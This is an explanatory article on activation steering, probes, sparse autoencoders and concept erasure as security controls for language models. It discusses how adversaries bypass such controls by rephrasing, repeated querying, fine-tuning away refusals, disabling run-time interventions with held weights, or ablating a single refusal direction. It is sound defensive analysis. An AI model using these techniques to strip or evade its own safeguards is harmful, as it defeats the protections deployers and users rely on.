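# Activation steering and concept restriction as security controls for language models

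## How concepts appear inside a language model

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while making each prediction, in order to change what it writes. Researchers have used it to shift a model's tone, truthfulness and readiness to refuse requests. It is also attractive for security because, if a topic such as legal advice corresponds to an identifiable part of those numbers, a developer could suppress that part to keep the model off the topic, however the user phrases the request. Concept restriction is a broader term for any method meant to stop a model from representing or using a chosen concept. How reliable such a restriction is depends on what the numbers are and in what sense they contain a concept.

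### From text to activations

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in a way that much later work relies on. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a question can depend on the words before it. The layers between them process each token separately. A last step turns the final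 vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The whole computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 layers, so it computes 96,000 activations for a conversation of a thousand tokens.

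Elhage and colleagues explain why we should not expect each entry in the residual stream to stand for a concept, with the 417th representing legal matters, for example, and the 418th sport. If we rotated the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly the same but have different numbers in every entry. If anything in the stream has a stable meaning, it is more likely to be a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the entries. They also note that information added by one layer stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, so there are many layers at which someone could intervene.

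### Concepts as directions

This literature uses "concept" in a loose sense and a strict one. In the loose sense, a concept is any property of text or meaning that labelled examples can mark as present or absent, such as a topic, a language or an intent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept more strictly, as a factor that one can vary in isolation, as when a sentence changes from French to English but keeps its meaning. Legal advice easily counts as a concept in the loose sense, but it fits the strict sense badly because it is hard to imagine a reply that stops being legal advice while everything else about it stays the same.

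The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that many concepts correspond, roughly, to directions in activation space. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact version, in which an activation h is a sum:

h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

The vector b is the same for every input. Each v is a direction of length one, nearly at right angles to the others, and each α measures how strongly that direction is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an input about the Matterhorn, which produces an activation that lies far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and perhaps along one for the Matterhorn itself. In practice, a concept direction is an estimate of one of these v's from data.

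Once a concept's direction is known, measuring or changing the concept in an activation takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose activations had only two entries, b were zero, and the concept direction were v = (0.6, 0.8). For the activation h = (3, 1), we measure the concept by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding a multiple of v strengthens the concept, and this is the basic operation of activation steering. For example, adding 2v gives (4.2, 2.6), which measures 4.6. Projection removes the part of an activation that lies along the concept direction. Here that means subtracting 2.6v, which leaves (1.44, −1.08) and reduces the measurement to zero. Real activations have many more entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Because their concept directions are only nearly at right angles, each measurement also picks up a little of other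 concepts.

This arithmetic began with word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector. Researchers already knew that "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen" when Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that vectors trained on Google News text also yield the pairing in their title. They took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he", found that one direction explained most of the variation among them, and subtracted it from words like "nurse" that ought to be neutral. Debiasing grew into the more general project of concept erasure as researchers tested whether a classifier could still recover the attribute afterwards. *Null It Out* (2020) reported that it often could, and proposed removing the direction the classifier relies on, training a new classifier, and repeating.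 *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula, proved that no linear classifier can detect the concept in the result, and applied the formula at every layer of a language model. Steering instead adds a direction to activations while the model runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, note that steering resembles the king-and-queen analogies and concede that precisely why it works is unclear.

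The linear representation hypothesis is unproven, though people often treat it as settled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone, and found that a substantial fraction assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. The strong form, that every feature a network uses has its own direction, is false as stated. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some features have their own direction, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose that such claims should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. That seems right, and it matters for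 security because a claim like "legal advice is a direction" is too vague to check. A checkable version would be "in this model, at layer 20, on these customer conversations, a linear rule separates legal advice from everything else with 2% error".

Researchers usually check whether a concept is present in a model's activations with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations without changing them. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The result can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The activations contained the information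 about the board in both cases, but the black and white labels didn't match how it was represented.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels. It is a trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an unexplained remainder. People then examine the features to work out what each one tracks. The dictionary covers only some of the concepts a model represents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features for one of the company's Claude models. It had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about individual street intersections. From such gaps, Olah inferred that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. If a developer searches a dictionary for legal advice and finds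 nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Reading, changing and removing

Reading a concept in a language model, controlling it, and removing it are separate achievements, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a single set of vectors both to read a model's activations and to change them, without removing anything the model could compute. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, for 171 emotion words. To get each word's vector, they averaged the residual-stream activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Measurements made with the vectors reflected the meaning of the text. Across nearly identical messages about taking Tylenol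 for back pain, they changed with the size of the dose. Adding the vectors to the activations also changed which of two activities the model chose. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens that described an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

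A probe can succeed by reading information that the model never uses to produce its output. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish forming a representation from using it, and accept only an intervention as evidence of use. A probe can also learn the wrong concept. Park and colleagues observe that if the French text in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly detect text about men.

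Another reason for caution is that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Both are lists of numbers as long as the activation, but they change differently when the activations are recorded in new units. If the new units make the first entry of every activation ten times larger, a steering vector needs a first entry ten times larger to have the same effect, while a probe needs a first weight ten times smaller to give the same readings. Turning one into the other therefore takes an extra assumption about how to measure lengths and angles in the space. Park and colleagues derive a measure under which the two coincide, but their theory covers only the model's last layer, and the experiments that Lee and colleagues survey mostly find steering most effective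 in the middle layers. People do sometimes steer successfully with probe weights, but a good probe does not guarantee that its weights will work for steering.

Removing the ability is a much stronger claim than either of these. Projecting out a direction at layer 20 does not change the model's weights. Layer 21 still receives the rest of the vector, (1.44, −1.08) in the toy example, and may be able to recover the concept from that or from the activations of other tokens. *LEACE* states what the stronger claim would require. If no classifier in some family can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that last condition, because the proof concerns linear classifiers and everything downstream of the intervention is a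 large nonlinear network.

### Where a control can sit

A furniture shop might use a customer-service model that must not give legal advice. A customer writes that a sofa arrived with a broken leg and asks whether they could take the shop to court if it refuses a refund. The model should explain how returns work but not address the question about court. The shop, or the developer who supplies its model, can try to enforce this in four places.

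The simplest controls act on the input before the model processes it. The shop can start every conversation with an instruction to refer legal questions to a lawyer, or it can run a classifier on the customer's message and divert anything that looks legal to a member of staff. The instruction is made of tokens like the rest of the prompt, so it influences the activations but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. The classifier checks the question before the model answers, so it will let through an innocent question about warranties even if the model's answer then includes an opinion on liability.

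A control inside the forward pass works on activations. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the common form as h ← h + λv, where h is the activation, v is the concept direction and λ is the strength. A negative λ pushes away from the concept, and the software repeats the operation on every forward pass until the reply is complete. The shop could apply this all the time, or only when a probe gives a high reading. If the direction is good, the control responds to what the customer means rather than to particular words. But the shop's warranty terms are legal prose, so a direction for legal advice is very likely also present in sentences the model is supposed to write. The shop also needs access to the activations, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

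The prompt still affects how a steered model behaves. Bigelow and colleagues model steering and prompting as influences on the odds that the model behaves according to a concept. Steering shifts the starting odds, the text in the context adds evidence for or against the concept, and the two effects add up on a logarithmic scale. They fitted this account to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on five sets of yes-or-no questions about personas. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. If the account also holds for topics like legal advice, which is uncertain, enough contrary text can outweigh steering of a fixed strength.

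The developer can instead put the restriction in the weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how every layer computes. Further training might teach the model to decline legal questions, or an edit might aim to destroy whatever the model uses to answer them. The restriction is then part of the model, so no extra software has to run alongside it, but the shop's legal department cannot turn it off temporarily to get help with a contract. Changing the weights also doesn't necessarily remove the ability, because a model that has learned to decline may still compute the answer internally without writing it.

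Last, the shop can leave the model unchanged and use an output filter, a rule or classifier outside the model that checks the draft reply and may block it. If the draft tells the customer that a small-claims court would probably rule in their favor, the filter can stop that sentence even if no one knows which layer or direction in the model produced it.

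## Stating what must be restricted, and against whom

Any of these four controls might reduce how often the shop's model gives legal advice. To count as a security control, it also needs a policy stating what the model must not do, a description of the adversary who might try to make the model do it, and a checkable claim about how well the policy holds against that adversary. Suppose steering cuts legal opinions from 40 to 2 per hundred test conversations. That is a good result if customers stray into legal questions by accident, but it is nearly worthless if one determined customer can find wording that still gets a legal opinion and share it.

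Companies usually have a usage policy already, but it tends to place obligations on users rather than on the system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends rewriting usage rules, such as a ban on using the model for cyber attacks, as requirements that safeguards must prevent users from doing so. A tester can show that a system fails such a requirement, whereas a user can break the original rule without anyone at the company having failed. The institute adds that the requirement should name the threat actors and any assumptions. The shop's version might read: "A customer who can only send messages, at most fifty a day, must not obtain an opinion on their own legal position in more than one conversation in a thousand."

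*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a much larger claim of this kind, in which a hypothetical developer argues that an AI assistant does not raise the expected harm from one form of misuse above a threshold. The adversary is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Paid testers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer plots how many harmful requests they fulfil against the time they spend. The resulting risk estimate depends on the smaller claims that the test requests resemble those of real attackers, that the testers are more capable on average than the novices, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. If the real attackers are more skilful than the testers, the estimate is too low, and the test results would not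 show the error.

### What the policy restricts

Even the term "legal advice" can be interpreted in different ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) includes a case in which Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, judged a reply telling someone who had been drinking that they were probably safe to drive. The reply carried a disclaimer that it was not legal advice. The model classified it as a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but not when given the full set of rules, partly because the reply urged caution. If the shop used a judge like this to label its training examples, which ones counted as legal advice would depend on the judge's instructions. A definition therefore needs to include decided cases, and the customer with the broken sofa could be the first.

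"Legal advice" can refer to a topic, a piece of knowledge, an intent or a behaviour. The topic is law, which includes the shop's own warranty terms. The knowledge might be how a small-claims court works, which the model could use without mentioning it. The intent is the customer's purpose in asking, such as suing the shop. The behaviour is giving an opinion on the customer's own legal position. The shop's policy concerns the behaviour, but the topic is much easier to label, so it is tempting to restrict the topic instead.

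In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) rewrote ordinary instructions to bring in five themes, including legal opinions and hate speech, and used the results to estimate a direction for each theme. They could then program a model to refuse requests on a theme, or to refuse everything else. Confining a model to hate speech worked better than confining it to legal opinions, and the method worked best for themes whose meaning was furthest from the others. Legal questions overlap with ordinary ones, so their boundary is harder to draw. The researchers also note that medical advice can be harmful in some settings and essential in a medical chatbot, so even a perfect topic detector would not determine what to block.

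Restricting a concept as broad as general chemistry can impede harmless uses while preventing little harm. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) lowered a small model's accuracy on chemistry exam questions while largely preserving its accuracy in other subjects. This would hinder a student revising for an exam or a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but someone planning a poisoning might mainly need help with matters that no chemistry exam covers. The exam score could therefore fall to the level of guessing with little effect on the harm, and a narrower restriction might prevent most of the harm while leaving the score almost unchanged.

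Intent is harder still, because it may not be in the text. Rauba and colleagues give the example of information about chemical hazards that a cleared researcher should receive and a member of the public should not. If both type the same conversation, the model computes the same activations, so no probe can tell them apart. The system needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified account.

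### What the adversary can do

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by whether they control the queries, the training data, the documents a model reads while it works, or the model itself. For concept restriction, it helps to rank adversaries by how much of the security control they can access.

The shop's customers can only send prompts and read replies. Instructions, steering and filters can all offer some protection against them, because all three run on machines that customers cannot access directly. The shop should also consider who else writes text that the model reads. If the model reads a supplier's web page while answering, the supplier can influence its activations without being a customer.

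An adversary who can send many prompts over time is more dangerous, even with no better access. Suppose a control lets a forbidden answer through with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, an adversary has a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and a 63% chance in a thousand. Rauba and colleagues use this calculation to argue against controls that only check or reshape a model's output. They argue that repeated querying cannot recover an ability that the model can no longer reach. That is true only if the restriction reduces the chance of success to zero. If a restriction inside the model leaves a one in a thousand chance per attempt, repeated querying gives the adversary the same chances as before.

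Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that a patient adversary can also assemble something forbidden from individually permissible answers. Limiting each reply doesn't limit what a customer can learn in a month, so the shop also needs controls that apply across conversations, such as rate limits and account suspensions. Clymer and colleagues include bans in their measure of effort by adding to a tester's recorded time whenever the system would have banned them.

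Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) separates attackers who can only upload data and observe the outputs from those who can read and change the weights. If attackers can only upload data and observe outputs, the provider still runs the model, so an output filter works much as before. The provider can also still apply steering, but the developer estimated the steering direction before the fine-tuning and would have to check that it still tracks the concept. Refusals trained into the model are the least dependable, because the customer's training changes the same weights. NIST lists removing refusals among the known uses of fine-tuning access.

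An adversary may hold the weights because the developer published them, an insider took them or they leaked. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) associates these three situations with full access. Whoever holds the weights can run the model locally and, as *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) notes, modify any component, so they can switch off any run-time intervention. Only a restriction in the weights can still work, and even then, according to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), modest fine-tuning can remove the safety training of open-weight models. Against such an adversary, a developer can usually defend at most a claim about how much data, computing and skill it would take to restore the ability. The AI Security Institute's principles leave model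 theft out of scope, so a hosted service that follows them should list the secrecy of its weights as an assumption.

### What a deployer can claim

Once the shop has specified its policy and its adversary, its developer could make any of several claims, which can be roughly ordered from weak to strong.

| Claim | What it would let the deployer promise |
|---|---|
| Fewer bad outputs on a test set | "On these 500 conversations, the control cut legal advice from 40% to 2%." |
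| A bound on a sampled population | "We are 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand conversations like last month's contain legal advice." |
| No recovery by a named class of predictors | "No linear classifier can detect the concept in this layer's activations better than a constant guess." |
| Activations kept in a learned safe set | "While the model writes, this layer's activations stay in the region that our classifier marks as acceptable." |
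| A smaller set of computations | "On customer requests, the model cannot perform some computations that it can perform at full strength." |

A test-set result extends to a larger population of conversations only if the developer draws the test conversations from it at random. If none of 3,000 randomly drawn conversations contains legal advice, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to an adversary who searches for wording that works, because those prompts aren't a random draw. Capable testers can give a better estimate of what an adversary could find, but NIST warns that evaluations may still underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

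The other claims are about the model's internal activations. Concept erasure can support the claim about predictors with a proof, but only for the population of activations that the developer considered. Software can enforce a safe set even on prompts nobody has tried. However, the set is only as good as the classifier that defines it, because a reply could contain legal advice while every activation stays inside the set.

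The claim about computations also applies to untried prompts, and Rauba and colleagues support it with a design they call nested least-privilege networks. They stress, however, that a given reduction in computations need not correspond to the loss of any particular capability, and that finding reductions that do requires experiments.

The ladder is only rough because a higher claim doesn't imply the ones below it. A model could pass every linear test at layer 20 and still give legal advice in a third of its conversations. Glukhov and colleagues leave activation-based methods out of their analysis for a related reason. They define a policy as a set of permitted texts, and an activation is at best a proxy for whether a text belongs to that set. They are right that a guarantee about activations is not a guarantee about text. But a developer can make a claim about the model's activations and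 also measure its outputs, and the shop should ask for both.

### Least privilege and the parts of a control

The idea of limiting the computations a model can perform comes from a computer security principle called least privilege. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a course page on design rules from 1975, quotes it as requiring every program and user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". NIST's *least privilege* glossary entry extends this to processes acting on a user's behalf. For example, a program that prints invoices should be able to read invoices but not the payroll, so that someone who takes over the program gets only the invoices.

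Rauba and colleagues observe that language models almost never work this way, since every user gets the same model with the same weights. A customer asking for a delivery date uses a system that its developer built for much harder questions. They propose to define privilege as the internal computations that a model can reach on a given request. A setting g fixes the level, and whatever the model can compute at a low setting it can also compute at a higher one. If r(x, y) is a score between 0 and 1 for reply y to request x, and u₀ is the lowest acceptable average score, the aim is to:

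minimise E[g(x)] subject to E[r(x, y)] ≥ u₀

where E means the average over requests and replies. Harm does not appear in this formula. A developer who solves it has the least privilege that keeps the model useful, and must show separately that the missing computations are the ones the harm requires.

They divide a control into a monitor, an allocator and an enforcer. The monitor collects signals about a request, the allocator turns them into a privilege setting, and the enforcer applies that setting inside the model. In the shop, the monitor could combine the account type with a probe for legal questions. The allocator could give the legal department full privilege and restrict customers. The enforcer would have to stop the model from assessing a customer's chances in court while still letting it explain returns.

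This division helps the shop find the cause if the customer with the broken sofa still gets a legal opinion. The probe may have missed one line about court in a long message about delivery, or someone may have given customer accounts the wrong setting. If the probe worked and the setting was correct, the enforcer failed.

Errors by the probe and the enforcer also add up. Suppose the shop restricts customers only when the probe detects a legal question. If the probe catches 95% of these questions and the enforcer stops 98% of the ones it catches, about 7% still get through. If the shop restricts every customer by default, the probe's misses no longer matter and only 2% get through, assuming the enforcer works equally well on the questions the probe would have missed. However, the restriction may then make ordinary answers worse. A default restriction also covers a conversation that turns to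 the law only in its fifth message, whereas a probe would have to check every message to catch the change.

The shop needs an allocator that sets privilege according to whether the person is entitled to an answer. The allocators that Rauba and colleagues tested would not suit it. Two of them start at the lowest privilege setting and raise it when the model is uncertain of its answer. This keeps privilege low on easy puzzles, such as checking whether brackets match, but a difficult legal question could get more privilege simply because it is difficult.

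Rauba and colleagues set four requirements for a least-privilege model:

- The deployer can set privilege precisely and reversibly, running one system at several levels.
- A lower setting really does shrink the set of computations the model can reach.
- Privilege and usefulness trade off in a stable way, so that the deployer can choose a good balance.
- A reduction affects some tasks more than others.

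An instruction in the prompt is easy to reverse, since the shop can leave it out when its lawyers use the model, but it doesn't remove any computations. A permanent edit to the weights might remove some, but it can't be reversed. Selective effects are probably the hardest requirement to meet here, because explaining a warranty and advising someone on their rights under it draw on much of the same knowledge.

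None of the four requirements mentions an adversary, so a system could meet all of them and still give a legal opinion to a customer who keeps rephrasing the question. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive prompting or further training may restore suppressed abilities, and they call threat models essential.

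## Finding a concept in the activations

Before the shop's developer can restrict legal advice inside the model, they need to find a pattern in the activations that tracks it. Most methods start with examples that contain the concept and similar examples that don't. The developer runs both sets through the model and records the activations at chosen layers and tokens. They then estimate a direction from the differences and test it on other examples.

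### Examples, tokens and layers

The examples determine what the direction represents. If the developer compares legal questions with questions about delivery, the direction will probably track the topic of law rather than the advice that the policy forbids. Pairs of replies to the same question fit the policy better. For example, one reply could tell the customer with the broken sofa that they would probably win in court, while the other explains how refunds work and suggests a lawyer. The two should match in length and tone, because any other consistent difference between the sets will also affect the direction.

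The developer doesn't need many examples. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 50 examples with each concept and 50 without it. The simplest estimate they used is the difference in means:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ h(yᵢ⁺) − (1/M) Σⱼ h(yⱼ⁻)

Here h(y) is the activation for example y, the N examples marked + contain the concept, and the M examples marked − do not. Suppose each activation has two entries, and the activations average (3, 3) over the legal replies and (1, 1) over the others. Then v is (2, 2), and adding v to the average for the other replies gives the average for the legal ones.

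Every example produces an activation for each of its tokens, so the developer must also choose which token's activation to record. Many methods use the last token, but the choice can greatly change the results. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, including fears, moods and areas of expertise, using the formatting tokens at the end of every prompt. With activations from the marker that opens the header of the model's turn, they could steer towards about 75% of the fears and 73% of the moods. With the marker that closes the same header, the figures were about 10% and 99%. Someone who tried only the closing marker would have wrongly concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

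The remedy, attention-guided extraction, uses the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each token draws on the others. It adds an instruction that evokes the concept, such as to speak as someone afraid of marriage, to the start of half the prompts. At each layer, it then records the activations at whichever formatting token draws most on that instruction. Because the instruction affects some prompts more than others, the method replaces yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention. It steers only at layers where that attention is higher than chance would explain. Choosing the token this way raised the share of concepts that could be steered from 49% to 78%, and the whole procedure raised it to about 95%. However, the benchmark measures whether steering can bring out a concept, not whether it can suppress one, as the shop wants to do.

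For the shop, the reply tokens matter most because any legal advice would appear there. A direction estimated at the end of the customer's question may track what the customer wants but not what the model is about to write.

Developers usually choose a layer by trying several. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested combinations of layer and strength on one set of prompts, then measured the success of the best combination on another set. They needed the second set because the best of many combinations scores well on the first set partly by luck, so that score would overstate how well it works.

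### Probes, dictionaries and neurons

A linear probe can be trained on the same labelled examples used to compute the difference in means, but it learns weights for telling legal activations from ordinary ones. Suppose the second entry of the toy activations varies a great deal for reasons unrelated to law. The difference in means still gives both entries equal weight, because the averages differ by 2 in each. A probe would put most of its weight on the first entry, which separates the two groups more reliably. The probe is therefore usually the better detector, but its weights don't describe how an ordinary activation differs from a legal one.

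The difference in means and the probe weights are closer in performance as steering vectors than this might suggest. Fan and colleagues compared them on three small models, counting a reply as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. Across all the strengths they tried, the difference in means succeeded 19% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B, against 11% for the probe weights, but the probe weights did slightly better on the other two models. The probe weights also needed strengths about twenty times larger on two of the three models, so a strength chosen for one method can't be reused for the other.

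Training an SAE requires no labels, but it takes a lot of text. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. A developer can skip this training if someone has published an SAE for the same model and layer, but must still work out which feature, if any, tracks legal advice.

To test whether SAEs find the right features, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which suggests that they may miss rare concepts.

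Nobody knows the true features in real activations, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with baselines in which they held some components at or near random values. The baselines scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on how well people or software can describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model's answers. A good score on these tests therefore isn't proof that the model itself uses a feature. The results don't show that SAEs learn nothing, because some baselines still had considerable room to learn. One let each direction change until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

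Descriptions of features can also mislead. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt. The researchers chose the groups for this property, so it may not be common, but a feature labelled "legal advice" still needs testing before use. The developer also can't check a steering vector by looking for the matching SAE feature inside it. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts in *Behavior Is Not Representation* and found the matching feature among the top twenty at most 0.4% of the time. The cause could be the vectors, the dictionary or both.

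Using the model's own neurons requires neither labels nor a dictionary. Neurons are the hidden units in the layers that process each token separately. Each one adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly it fires. Many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, so researchers long considered them too muddled to interpret, but several results from 2026 are more favourable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they fire.

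*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers an explanation for the earlier pessimism. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in response to questions about both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it seems incoherent if judged only by the inputs that activate it. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that selected neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text but usually lose to classifiers trained for the job. The selected neurons work about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

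| Method | What it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Tens or hundreds of matched examples | As a first attempt at changing what the model writes |
| Linear probe | The same examples, with labels | To detect the concept, for instance to decide when a control should act |
| SAE feature | A dictionary for this model and layer, and a way to select the feature | To explore which concepts are present before labelling any data |
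| The model's own neurons | Access to the weights, and passages that make each neuron fire | When there are no labels and no suitable dictionary |
| Attention-guided extraction | An instruction that reliably evokes the concept, and access to attention weights | When a fixed token gives a weak direction |

### Concepts the model can represent but not use

Any of these methods can find a direction that tracks legal advice perfectly but has no effect on what the model writes. In the earlier toy example, the concept direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the activation was (3, 1). Suppose the next layer multiplies the first entry by 0.8 and the second by −0.6, and uses only the sum, which is 1.8. Adding twice the concept direction changes the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises the probe's reading from 2.6 to 4.6, but the next layer's sum is still 1.8.

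*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between reading and control on a medical task. The researchers gave models 400 descriptions of patients. Physicians had judged 144 of these to involve a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction, and 256 to be harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%) in its written replies. But a linear probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.982, which means it scores a random hazardous case higher than a random harmless one about 98% of the time.

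That figure probably overstates how well the model represented hazards. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only recognised whether a text was written by a physician or was a real patient message would therefore reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The researchers also subtract 45% from 98% and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things, since the share of hazards a model flags depends on how readily it flags cases in general.

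They then tried four methods of correcting the missed hazards and counted how many correct detections each method spoiled. One method used Steerling-8B, which its developer built to pass its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. The other three used Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting labelled concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
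| Raising 20 hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting the last token's activation at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a steering vector at layer 23, highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts in Steerling corrected 26 missed hazards and undid 29 correct detections, so choosing concepts related to the hazard gave no advantage. The steering vector at its highest strength did best, but it corrected only about a quarter of the missed hazards. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five, while a random direction corrected seven.

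These results don't establish the fundamental limits of steering that Basu and colleagues suggest they reveal. They trained their SAE on only about 63,000 activations, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens. They also built the steering vector from the difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed. Its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50, so they were steering largely along something other than what the probe had detected. The results still support the narrower conclusion that Basu and colleagues could not tell from a probe's high accuracy whether they could control the model. Nor could they tell where to try, since the probes did almost as well at layer 3 as at layer 23.

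### Whether one direction is enough

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in chat models. They found that adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues asked how many directions it takes to steer a behaviour. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, beyond which more directions add little.

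The study covered two kinds of refusal. In a safety refusal, a model refuses a harmful request because of its safety training. In a general refusal, it refuses a harmless request because an instruction tells it to. For safety refusals, the study compared activations on harmful and harmless prompts. For general refusals, it compared replies that refused a harmless question with replies that answered it. Using 200 pairs for each kind, it extracted one, two, three or five directions by three standard methods and tested them on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

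Removing one direction was enough to suppress safety refusals in both models, and different extraction methods found different directions that worked about equally well. Removing even five directions was not enough to suppress general refusals. It barely reduced them in Llama, and in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the replies incoherent. Removing the directions for safety refusals did little to suppress general ones. A control built for one kind of refusal would therefore have little effect on the other, even though the two kinds are worded much the same.

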